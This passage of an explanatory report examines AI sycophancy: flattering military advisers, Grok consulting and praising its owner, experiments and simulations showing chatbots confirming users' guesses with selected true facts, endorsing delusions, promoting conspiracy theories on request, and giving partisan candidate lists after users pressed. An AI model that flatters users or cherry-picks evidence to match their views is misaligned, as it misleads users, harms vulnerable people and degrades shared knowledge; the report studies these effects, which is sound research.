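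Much of this advice falls outside existing rules. Rosen and Anderson-Samways explain in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons does not cover systems that recommend targets or rank plans for a human commander. Policymakers have tended to assume that such systems are safe because a person still makes the decision. That assumption is weakest for a sycophantic system, because the system repeats a mistake suggested by the person who is supposed to catch it.

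*AI for Military Decision Making*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes that military units appoint an officer responsible for AI and record system flaws and user mistakes, much as they already do for accidents. An earlier CSET report, *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage*, advises involving senior decision-makers in testing the systems they will rely on. These tests would reveal more if the decision-makers sometimes stated a mistaken view on purpose. Incident records are less likely to expose sycophancy, because when an assistant agrees with a commander, nobody notices anything unusual until the plan fails, and perhaps not even then.

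The danger may also extend beyond individual targets. *Computer says, "war"?* (2026) argues that existing AI systems are beginning to influence whether states go to war. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) warns that the Pentagon's rapid adoption of commercial AI could weaken the US military's ability to tell fact from fiction.

### Autocrats and the data they frighten people into producing

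An autocrat has an extreme version of the boss's problem, since people who disagree may lose much more than a bonus. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* sets out a model in which the problem reinforces itself. Repression makes a dictator safer for now, but it also makes losing power more dangerous. The dictator therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, which raises the chance of a disastrous decision. Even a rational dictator can end up without accurate information in this way.

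*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI can undermine autocracies by "reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*). When officials falsify statistics to protect their careers and citizens hide what they think, a system that learns from their data will reproduce the government's own account. The mistake can keep growing because few people are free to point it out. Others expect AI to solve this problem for autocrats. The historian Yuval Harari argued in 2018 that AI could let a dictatorship collect and use information better than a democracy.

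In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) later called these arguments "plausibility claims" and reported a test of a similar idea by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student. Yang used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a Chinese company's actual model for detecting politically sensitive content. Because people had censored themselves, the posts contained few examples of what they might say in a crisis, so AI trained on them was bad at recognising such speech. Adding more Weibo posts barely helped, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which was uncensored, improved accuracy significantly.

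Yang's result supports the claim that fear distorts the data. It doesn't show that any ruler has made a decision because of flattering AI, and detecting forbidden posts is quite different from giving advice. The result also suggests that an autocrat can partly correct the distortion by learning from people abroad who are free to speak. Farrell points out that this makes autocracies depend on the open societies they compete with.

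### Governments that buy AI and owners who appear in its answers

The United States government has officially asked for truthful AI. In July 2025, President Donald Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* directed federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them not to favour ideological dogmas. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to write these principles into their contracts.

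The principle of truth-seeking would rule out factual sycophancy if agencies took it literally. But the order is a stated preference, and people disagree about what the government really wants. The order says that developers had already sacrificed accuracy to ideology, and cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in its images. Critics object that the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma, so officials could treat views they dislike as false. A company that wants a contract would then have a reason to learn what officials believe and train its model to match.

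Prendergast's model suggests that this pressure would be strongest on subjects where officials have made their opinions very clear and nobody can soon check who is right. Agencies could avoid much of the argument by testing whether an AI model corrects an official who is wrong about an undisputed fact, such as the date of a treaty or the total of a budget.

A model can also be biased towards its owners. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Willison reproduced this by asking Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. xAI explained that the model had reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and had looked for what the company or Musk might have said. The company then changed the model's instructions.

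In November 2025, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk responded that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into saying "absurdly positive things about me". The incident shows that a company can release a model that flatters its owner, whether or not it intended to. It doesn't prove that anyone at xAI wanted the praise, since people can push a chatbot into ridiculous answers.

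An AI model that favours its owner is like a financial adviser who recommends the product that pays a commission. This isn't sycophancy in the usual sense, because the praise is for someone other than the user, and users have no obvious reason to like it. Users easily noticed the bias when the claim was about Musk's fitness, but they would find it much harder to notice if a model slightly favoured its owner's products or political views.

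### Who in an organisation wants agreement

"Organisations prefer flattery" can mean that people in them like it, that organisations receive it without wanting it, or that organisations themselves want it. The strength of the evidence varies widely between these claims.

Good evidence shows that individuals reward flattery. Park and colleagues describe earlier research in which managers and directors who flattered a chief executive were more likely to get that executive's recommendation for a seat on another company's board. Other studies linked flattery to better performance reviews and higher pay. People giving these rewards had something to lose, so their choices are stronger evidence than a rating. But flattery won more recommendations when it was subtle, so the executives may have thought they were rewarding good judgement. Many users who rated flattering chatbots highly seem to have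 made the same mistake.

The yes-man model and rating shopping give strong theoretical support to the claim that organisations get flattery without wanting it. The claim also fits how companies buy AI. A company that wants frank advice may still buy a model trained partly on the approval of ordinary users, and that model may tend to agree with the company's staff too. This is plausible, but it would take a study of actual companies to show how often it happens and how much harm it does.

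The claim that organisations want flattery has the least evidence. Bénabou's *Groupthink* offers one reason it might sometimes be true. In his model, people who dread bad news can choose to ignore it, and this denial spreads when it harms others. Suppose a company's managers ignore signs that a product will fail. Their denial worsens the company's prospects, which makes the truth more painful for everyone else and gives them a stronger reason to ignore it too. The whole company may come to welcome an adviser who says that all is well. Denial that benefits others tends to limit itself instead.

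Few studies directly test what institutions prefer. A good test would offer organisations two equally capable AI models, one of which agrees more readily with its user, and record which one they buy. It would also vary who makes the choice. If the managers who use the model pick the agreeable one, but the finance department picks the frank one after seeing how much each model's mistakes cost, the preference for flattery comes from the managers, and the company could reduce its influence by changing who decides.

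## What agreeable advice does to a person's beliefs

In the experiments on quarrels, people who received flattering answers became more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. Agreement can mislead even a careful person who does not want flattery, if the adviser picks evidence to fit the person's opinion and the person takes it for a fair sample.

### How careful reasoning leads to a false belief

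Bayes' rule gives the correct way to update a belief when new evidence arrives. If *h* is a hypothesis and *d* is a piece of evidence, then:

P(*h* given *d*) = P(*d* given *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*d*)

P(*h*) is how likely the hypothesis seemed before the evidence came in. P(*d* given *h*) is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(*d*) is how likely the evidence was overall, whether or not the hypothesis is true.

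Suppose a man is 50% sure that a herbal supplement improves sleep, and he asks an assistant what other people have reported. If the supplement works, 80% of reports will be favourable. If it doesn't, 40% will be, because some people sleep better by chance. A favourable report should raise his confidence to 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 67%, and an unfavourable one should lower it to 25%.

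In fact, the supplement doesn't work. A fair assistant picks reports at random, so about two in five are favourable. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider an assistant that instead picks examples as if the user's hypothesis were true. If the man says he thinks the supplement works, about four in five of the reports he sees will be favourable. The table shows how his confidence might change over five reports from each assistant:

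| Report | From the fair assistant | His confidence | From the sycophantic assistant | His confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Favourable | 67% | Favourable | 67% |
| 2 | Unfavourable | 40% | Favourable | 80% |
| 3 | Unfavourable | 18% | Favourable | 89% |
| 4 | Favourable | 31% | Unfavourable | 73% |
| 5 | Unfavourable | 13% | Favourable | 84% |

He does the arithmetic correctly in both cases. All ten reports could be genuine, and the sycophantic assistant includes one that counts against the supplement. His only mistake is to think that the assistant ignored his opinion when it chose which reports to pass on. If he knew how it chose, he would disregard all five of its reports, because he would have seen the same mixture whether or not the supplement worked.

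Batista and Griffiths prove that conversations like this don't bring people closer to the truth on average. Suppose 100 people are each 50% sure that the supplement works, and half tell the assistant that it works while half say that it doesn't. The assistant gives favourable reports to 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, or 60 people in all. Those 60 become 67% sure that the supplement works, and the other 40 become 25% sure. The average belief is still 50% (0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 25%).

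The average new belief equals the old one, whatever the numbers are. To get that average, each possible result of Bayes' rule is multiplied by the chance of seeing that evidence, and the products are added. With this assistant, that chance is P(*d*), which is also the denominator in Bayes' rule. The two cancel, and the sum is P(*h*), the old belief.

However, each person who keeps talking to the assistant and states their current opinion each time drifts towards certainty, either that the supplement works or that it doesn't. Because the average stays at 50%, about half end up sure that it works. If they had begun with better evidence and were 90% sure that it didn't work, about one in ten would still end up sure that it did. Fair reports would eventually lead nearly all of them to the truth.

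### A puzzle about three numbers

Batista and Griffiths tested this with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sequences. People typically guessed something like "even numbers rising by two" and then proposed sequences that fitted the guess, such as 8-10-12. These always followed the rule, which was that the numbers had to rise, so people became confident in a rule that was too narrow.

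In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences. In each of three rounds, the 557 participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose the sequences:

| How the chatbot chose sequences | People who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
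|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default model, with no instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the default model. Most of them still failed, but their confidence had fallen sharply, so they knew they didn't have the answer. People who used the default model did about as badly as those whose model was instructed to confirm their guesses. Neither model had to give false information, because 8-10-12 does follow the rule.

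Another version of the chatbot had instructions to praise people's thinking and make them feel intelligent, but none about which sequences to choose. Among its users, 11.8% found the rule, about twice the rate for the default model, so praise doesn't seem to be what held people back.

The chatbot that contradicted people's guesses may have helped no more than the one that confirmed them, as the gap between the two was small enough to be chance. This may be because a sequence that contradicts one narrow guess can suggest another. For example, someone who has guessed "rising by two" and then sees 2-8-14 might switch to "rising by equal steps". A random sequence such as 14-4-8 would rule out both guesses.

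The puzzle is well suited to exposing this problem because confirming examples are most misleading when a person's guess is narrower than the truth, and 2-4-6 leads people to guess narrowly. Participants also had little at stake, typically finished in under six minutes, and couldn't test their own sequences. Outside the experiment, a user can ask an assistant for counterexamples, though people rarely look for evidence against their own ideas.

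Batista and Griffiths suggest that training on human approval could explain the default model's choices, but so could a tendency to treat a stated guess as a request for examples. The choices may therefore not have been flattery, but their effect on the user is the same in either case.

Of the people who saw random sequences, 16% left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. People may be less willing to continue when the evidence keeps proving them wrong.

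### A simulated conversation with a flatterer

In a real conversation, the user's opinion affects the chatbot's answer, which then affects the user's next message. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates this loop to explain how some people become convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with a chatbot.

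The simulated user wants to know, for example, whether vaccines are safe, and begins 50% sure. In the simulation, vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
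3. The chatbot makes one claim. In an impartial round, it reports one of the two facts at random. In a sycophantic round, it makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if the claim is false.
4. The user applies Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each claim that supports the user's opinion multiplies the odds she gives it by 60/40, or 1.5. Suppose she happens to start by saying that vaccines are dangerous, and the chatbot keeps supporting her. Her confidence rises from 50% to 60%, then 69%, then 77%, and each rise makes her more likely to repeat the opinion. After 12 supporting claims, she is more than 99% sure.

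The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, and counted how many users became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. With an impartial chatbot, almost none did. Significantly more did when only 10% of rounds were sycophantic. When every round was sycophantic, half of them did, because the user's first stated opinion determined which belief the chatbot would reinforce.

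To separate the effect of agreement from the effect of false claims, the researchers also tested a chatbot that made claims at random, regardless of what the user thought. It misled users too, but significantly less often than the flattering chatbot.

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. One stopped the chatbot from making anything up but still let it choose which true fact to report. Fewer users ended up with false beliefs, but sycophancy still increased the number who did.

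When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, an impartial chatbot supports her 40% of the time. A flatterer that must choose between two true facts supports her unless both point the other way, which happens 36% of the time (0.6²), so it supports her 64% of the time. With five facts to choose from, it would support her 92% of the time. Real assistants have far more than five, so a ban on false statements might protect their users less than it protects the simulated users.

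The other remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot may flatter her. She doesn't know how often it does, so she estimates this from its answers as the conversation continues. Warned users became sure of the falsehood much less often than unwarned ones. But when between 10% and 50% of rounds were sycophantic, they still did so more often than users of an impartial chatbot.

At higher levels of flattery, users could detect it more easily and learned to distrust the chatbot, so the rate fell again. These users avoided the false belief but learned little about vaccines, and their confidence stayed near 50%.

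The two remedies don't combine well. When the user had been warned, a flatterer limited to true facts was more likely to mislead her than one that could also make things up. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selected truths leave fewer signs of flattery. They compare the warned user to the judge in a well-known economic model, where a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate by choosing what evidence to present, even though the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

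It is hard to say how sycophantic real assistants are on this scale. As a rough guide, Chandra and colleagues cite SycEval's results, which would put the share of sycophantic rounds at 50 to 70%. But SycEval measures whether a model gives in after a user objects, and most messages to a chatbot aren't objections.

### What flattery does to political opinions

People who haven't been warned that a chatbot is flattering them do tend to assume it is impartial. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots, mostly about politics. Participants saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. Both kinds had instructions to take one side, so people seem to have noticed the bias mainly when it went against them.

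According to PsyPost, the first experiment assigned 1,083 Americans to one of four conversations. Three groups discussed gun control with GPT-4o, which had instructions to validate one group's views and question another's, and no special instructions for the third. The fourth group talked about owning cats and dogs. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their opinion on gun control and how certain they were of it. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, using GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

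The flattering chatbots made people more extreme in their opinions and more certain of them. The chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This effect on self-ratings may not last, because the three-week study of personal advice did not find it.

The effect of the disagreeing chatbots is less clear. The researchers write in their summary that these chatbots made opinions less extreme and less certain. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports only that, in the same study, chatbots instructed to flatter or disagree "sometimes" shifted attitudes. It also reports that the standard models had no effect on attitudes, so the increase in extremity came from chatbots that the researchers had deliberately made more flattering than usual.

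The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested which part of flattery changes people's minds. Some of the flattering chatbots gave facts supporting the person's view, while others only validated it. The disagreeing chatbots came in two corresponding versions, and the researchers used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to check that the results didn't depend on one model. One-sided facts were the main reason that opinions became more extreme and certain, while validation was the main reason that people enjoyed the conversation.

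This fits the number puzzle, where the choice of examples mattered more than praise. It also means that even if a company removed every compliment from an assistant, the assistant could still strengthen people's opinions by selecting facts that support them. Users might enjoy this assistant less, but they would have less reason to suspect it.

### What the models leave out

The simulated user treats every supporting claim as new, but real people have often heard it before. In the experiment on economic decisions, 62% of the default chatbot's arguments supported the way the person was already leaning, close to the 64% for the simulated flatterer that reports only true facts. Yet talking to the default chatbot drew people's choices together, whereas the simulation implies it should have pushed them further apart. Choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among other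 people, so practice with AI didn't seem to make people more vulnerable to agreeable advice.

In the number puzzle, by contrast, people knew nothing about the rule beforehand and had no opposing examples to learn from when a chatbot showed them only confirming ones. So agreement is probably most misleading when people know little about a subject and the assistant leaves out the other side completely.

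People also vary in how they react when they notice flattery. Chandra and colleagues' warned user always trusts the chatbot less, but the researchers cite studies in which some people became more sceptical while others accepted the flattery or even welcomed it. One participant described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Two men in well-known cases of delusion, Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but their false beliefs continued to grow.

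Many users don't seem very worried about sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern in about 9.5% of the discussions it analysed, particularly about AI validating harmful thoughts and bad decisions.

The simulated user also has no friends, books or other sources of information. Suppose she keeps telling a flattering chatbot that vaccines are dangerous, and the chatbot reports only true facts. Out of 100 replies, 64 will support her and 36 will oppose her, a balance of 28 in favour of the falsehood. Out of 100 facts from a fair source, 40 would support her and 60 would oppose her, a balance of 20 against it. If she hears two facts from fair-minded friends for every reply from the chatbot, she will move back towards the truth on average.

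This works only if she keeps talking to her friends and they don't all share her opinion. Flattering advice may make such conversations less likely. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* found that people felt less need to discuss a problem further after talking to the flattering assistant. Some users in the discussions about ChatGPT also worried that it encourages people to cut off friends who disagree with them.

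### Chatbots and delusions

Doctors and journalists have described people who became convinced, during long conversations with chatbots, that they had made a great discovery or that the chatbot was conscious. This is often called "AI psychosis", but *The Parallel Consultation* points out that it isn't an established diagnosis. Chandra and colleagues note that a support group, the Human Line Project, has documented almost 300 cases, and that serious cases have been linked to at least 14 deaths.

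Documented cases of chatbot use worsening psychosis are rare among psychiatric patients. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at a US medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 people (0.013% of the total) with a psychotic disorder whose chatbot use had apparently made their symptoms worse. The true number is probably higher, because the search could find only cases in which staff asked about chatbots or patients mentioned them, and someone recorded it.

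OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. That would be about 560,000 of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. The estimate includes people who would have been ill anyway, and OpenAI warns that any system for detecting such rare conversations will also flag some healthy people. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's, but theirs counts patients whom a chatbot seems to have harmed, while OpenAI's counts users with possible symptoms, whatever the cause.

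It is harder to establish whether chatbots cause delusions. The chatbot seemed to have worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, and seemed to have triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. But 17 of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, so an early stage of illness may be a particularly risky time to use a chatbot. Most of the cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, but many more people were also using chatbots by then.

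A Danish study of psychiatric records found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have had harmful consequences, including 11 whose delusions got worse, according to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, advises caution for people with severe mental illnesses such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

Individual cases often have several possible causes. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties whose manic episode they attribute to drugs. The chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice, so it may have worsened the episode without starting it.

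To study how delusions develop, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed 390,447 messages from the conversations of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Many came from a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them, so they aren't typical users. About 29% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion, compared with 15% of the users' messages.

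*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) documents extreme flattery in such conversations. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, for example by describing an idea as potential "multibillion-dollar IP".

Mehta and colleagues tested whether the chatbots only echoed their users. A statistical model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the messages much better than one in which only the users influenced the chatbots. A user's delusional message had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot's replies, while the chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. This is evidence of a feedback loop, though the order of messages can't prove that one caused another. An experiment could, but trying to induce delusions would be unethical.

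Over whole conversations, the strongest influence was that of the chatbots' earlier messages on their later ones. Sycophancy may therefore help bring a delusion into a conversation, and the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with its earlier messages may then keep it there. Chandra and colleagues' simulation doesn't include this tendency, because its chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion.

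Newer models seem to handle these conversations better. Mental health experts who reviewed difficult conversations for OpenAI found 39% fewer undesirable responses from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes Spiral-Bench, a test in which one AI model plays a vulnerable user for 20 turns, and reports that GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o and pushed back more. Mehta and colleagues recommend also testing whether an assistant can correct itself after it has already endorsed a delusion.

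## Public knowledge and trust when many people consult the same few systems

So many people now use chatbots that even small effects on individual beliefs could add up across a society. One prediction is that groups will drift further apart, because each person gets private agreement, has less reason to talk to people who disagree, and may choose an assistant that suits their political side. The opposite prediction is that views will converge and fringe beliefs will lose ground, because most people will hear similar facts from a few systems trained on much the same material.

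In experiments on individuals, Rathje and colleagues' flattering chatbots made political opinions more extreme, while Conlon and Schwardmann's default chatbot made people's decisions more similar.

### Assistants that suit each side

Some developers already offer openly political assistants. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* describes a Washington Post test that compared one of them, Arya, from the social network Gab, with five better-known models. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* covers two openly political chatbots and five mainstream ones, and warns that AI could fracture along ideological lines.

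Mainstream assistants are still the most widely used. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 44% of US adults said they use ChatGPT and 24% said they use Gemini, compared with 8% for Grok.

But people may also sort themselves among mainstream assistants. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied people who asked a chatbot to check posts on the social network X. Those who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of those who asked Perplexity, a rival chatbot. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) uses a simulation and retrained models to explore the effects of such sorting. If each company trains its assistant on approval from users who lean to one side politically, the assistants can diverge, even if no company set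 out to build a partisan one.

A single assistant can also treat people differently. NPR posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter and asked five chatbots about races in New York, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). All five declined at first to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, including a claim that the voter was "in a hurry", four gave both the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates to suit their views. None did so for the independent.

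This isn't necessarily flattery. A voter who cares most about abortion rights and gets a list of candidates who support them has received a reasonable answer. Separation threatens public knowledge when assistants also change facts or leave out ones the user won't like.

Audits show that the user's politics can affect other answers besides lists of candidates. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used 7,500 realistic conversations with six assistants on five topics. Whether an assistant agreed, argued or declined to engage depended partly on the user's political identity and partly on which assistant it was. Claude, for example, refused to engage with most users but engaged more with conservatives, without taking their side. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), ChatGPT inferred users' politics from its memory and custom instructions, then adjusted its answers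 on other topics to match.

Verdicts on specific factual claims may vary less from user to user. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), an experiment with fact-checkers whose politics did or did not match the participants', the chatbots were highly consistent when different people asked about the same headline.

AI can also change what people say to one another. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compared political discussions before and after ChatGPT's release. AI-assisted replies tended to agree with the post they answered, which reinforced people's positions when both were on the same side and moderated them when they weren't. The reinforcing effect was larger, so positions became more polarised overall, although the tone became less hostile. The study had to estimate which replies people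 had written with AI, and errors in those estimates could distort the result.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence for convergence is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). People who believed a conspiracy theory either discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them evidence tailored to their version of the theory, or talked to the model about something else. Discussing the theory reduced belief in it by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. With a 20% reduction, someone who started at 80 on a 100-point scale would drop to 64 and still lean towards the theory.

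*Science* later issued an expression of concern about the paper. The researchers had found errors in their public dataset and inconsistencies in how they had screened participants, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Costello and colleagues' corrected data, released in September 2026, cover 2,044 believers and still show a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

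Related experiments extend the finding to politically sensitive beliefs. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Talking to AI reduced their confidence in those claims, and the strongest believers changed most. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues report a similar effect in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

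AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories even when few facts are available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. In both cases, discussing a conspiracy theory about the event with AI reduced belief in it by about 7 points out of 100, compared with an unrelated conversation. It also worked better than a sheet of known facts, and the effect did not differ reliably between political parties. Results for beliefs about later events were mixed.

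*Just the Facts* (2026) investigated why these conversations work. According to an earlier summary of the paper, 1,297 people took part in eight variations of the experiment. The effect persisted when researchers revealed the AI's persuasive goal, halved the length of its answers, or replaced the conversation with one tailored message. It shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade people without factual evidence and arguments, and rapport seemed to matter little.

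However, the researchers had told the AI to argue against the theory. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested what happens when it argues for one instead. Their 3,996 participants each chose a theory they were unsure about. The table shows how much their belief changed, in points out of 100:

| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
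|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

In the first two rows, AI was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. Instructing the model to be accurate removed most of the harm, but not all, because it could still mislead with selected true facts. Of four newer models included in a later experiment, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied. So whether people converge on the truth depends on how companies build their models.

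The convergence prediction gets more support from what people were willing to post online. The proportion who would share a post supporting a conspiracy theory fell by 24 percentage points after the AI argued against the theory, but rose by no more than 9 points with any model after the AI argued for it. People may therefore pass on corrections more readily than new conspiracy theories, though the posts in the experiment were imaginary.

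Ordinary users don't usually ask an assistant to debunk claims, and they may push back when it disagrees. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a test in which users repeatedly made the same false statement to seven models. Depending on the model, 0.08% to 12.3% of the answers affirmed it. Most of these models would therefore usually correct a stubborn user, but the worst would agree about one time in eight.

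### Asking a chatbot whether a post is true

People on X often reply to a post by asking "@grok is this true?" and usually get a public answer within seconds. Renault and colleagues counted about 1.67 million fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots.

On posts that both Grok and Perplexity had checked, the bots agreed 52.6% of the time, but in 13.6% of cases one called the claim true and the other called it false. Since Republicans tend to ask Grok and Democrats tend to ask Perplexity, these contradictions could drive the parties apart even if neither bot flatters anyone.

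Human fact-checkers disagree too. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite newer figures from the same research, based on 188 posts. Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the professionals agreed with one another (59.3%).

Wack and Warren examined 47,899 more requests to Grok from early 2026. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts true. This is some evidence against flattery, because people who ask for a fact-check often doubt the post, and a bot that always confirmed their doubts would rarely call a post true. But about a quarter of the requests were rhetorical or contained no real question, and nobody recorded what users believed beforehand. Only 30% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so users often had little to check.

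Fact-checks from AI improve people's beliefs. In Renault and colleagues' experiment with 1,592 Americans, they worked about as well as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, though not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Accurate answers may therefore not bring people closer to agreement if one side distrusts the assistant that gives them.

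AI may also displace other ways of checking facts. In X's Community Notes system, volunteers write corrections and other volunteers rate them. Indicator's *Grok is this true?* describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who found that the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes, and ratings all fell relative to the earlier trend in the three months after Grok's launch. Other changes at X could have contributed. By early 2026, Grok was answering about 30 questions for every post in Wack and Warren's sample that displayed a note.

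### How a shared AI can distort what everyone knows

If AI replaces independent sources, people may agree with each other more but know less. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when an AI learns from people's beliefs and people then learn from the AI.

Each person in the model starts with an independent estimate of some fact. The errors are random, so the best available answer is the average of all the estimates. But people hear only from those they know, and in each round they average the opinions around them until everyone agrees. The "learning gap" is the distance between the belief they settle on and the best available answer.

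The AI gives everyone the same answer, which it updates like this:

new answer = ρ × old answer + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of people's current beliefs

A low ρ means the AI updates quickly. The weights show how much each group counts in its training. People then combine the AI's answer with what they hear from one another.

For example, suppose 200 people live in the east of a town and 100 in the west, and they want to know what share of local homes could flood. The easterners' estimates average 10% and the westerners' average 4%, so the best available answer is 8%. People are three times as likely to be in touch with someone from their own side of town as with someone from the other. If everyone gives the AI's answer a weight of 20%, and ρ is 0.5, the model gives these results:

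| Easterners' weight in the AI's training | Belief the town settles on |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.4% |
| 90% | 8.8% |
| 67%, their share of the population | 8.3% |
| 50% | 7.9% |
| 30% | 7.4% |

Without AI, the town settles on a slightly high figure, because easterners mostly hear from one another and have more influence than their numbers justify. An AI trained mainly on easterners makes this error worse. Giving westerners extra weight helps at first, then overcorrects.

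A developer can't just choose 50%, because the best weight depends on how much the two sides mix. If they mixed freely, the town would reach 8% without AI, and the 50% weighting would lower that to 7.7%. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when the AI updates quickly enough, almost no choice of weights improves learning in every community they consider. A fast AI keeps learning from beliefs it has just influenced and feeds their distortions back to people. When the AI updates slowly enough, some weights improve learning in all of those communities.

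In the model, specialised AIs help people learn more about every topic than they would without AI, provided that each AI learns about one topic from the group that knows about it and that group relies on it most. Replacing these AIs with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic. The specialised AIs divide people by what they know rather than by what they want to hear, so this result doesn't support partisan assistants.

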